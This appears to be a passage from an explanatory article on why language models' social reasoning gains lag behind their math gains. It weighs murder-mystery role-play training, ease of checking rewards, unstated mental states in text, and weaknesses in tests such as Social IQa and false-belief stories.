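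It isn't clear that the model became better at the game. When trained models played every part in the simpler script, the innocent characters' win rate fell from 40.7% to 29.4%. Cai and colleagues attribute this to more skilful killers, but the innocent characters won even less often (25.6%) when only they were trained and the killer was the original model. Other measures of social skill mostly improved, but two of the four, for interaction and for staying in character, relied on another language model's judgement.

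### Other possible explanations

Developers can easily produce and reward correct answers in mathematics because a program can check them. Walsh and colleagues changed the numbers in word problems, discarded solutions whose code wouldn't run, and rewarded only correct results. Lu and colleagues showed that a program can write and mark belief stories just as easily. It can't do the same for a tactful reply or a question about someone's feelings, on which even people often disagree. The vote in a murder mystery gives a clear result but doesn't show which remarks helped. Ease of checking is therefore a good explanation for differences that arise in later training, but it can't explain why GSM8K scores rose more steeply with size than Social IQa scores among Llama 2's base models, which weren't trained with such rewards.

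Text may also leave too much about mental states unstated. A novelist who sends David out of the room seldom adds that he now doesn't know where the wine is, because readers can work it out. OLMo 2 relies heavily on the word "thinks", which is consistent with having learned mostly from passages where writers do mention beliefs. But the information can't be entirely missing, since false-belief accuracy improves with model size and Social IQa answers draw on literature and conversation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pre-training models on text without any Sally-Anne stories to see whether the same habits appear. It would be just as useful to repeat OLMo 2's short mid-training experiments at several model sizes, with fiction and dialogue in place of mathematics.

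The evidence is strongest for a third explanation, that the social tests are worse at detecting improvement. Showing models the answer options in Social IQa makes the gain from size much larger, even though the models and their training stay the same. Disputed answers hide some of the remaining improvement. Belief stories have a different weakness, because a 0.5B model can score 88% on the hardest ones after training on a few thousand answers. Training can also raise GSM8K scores quickly, since less than a billion tokens of well-chosen text can more than double a model's score.
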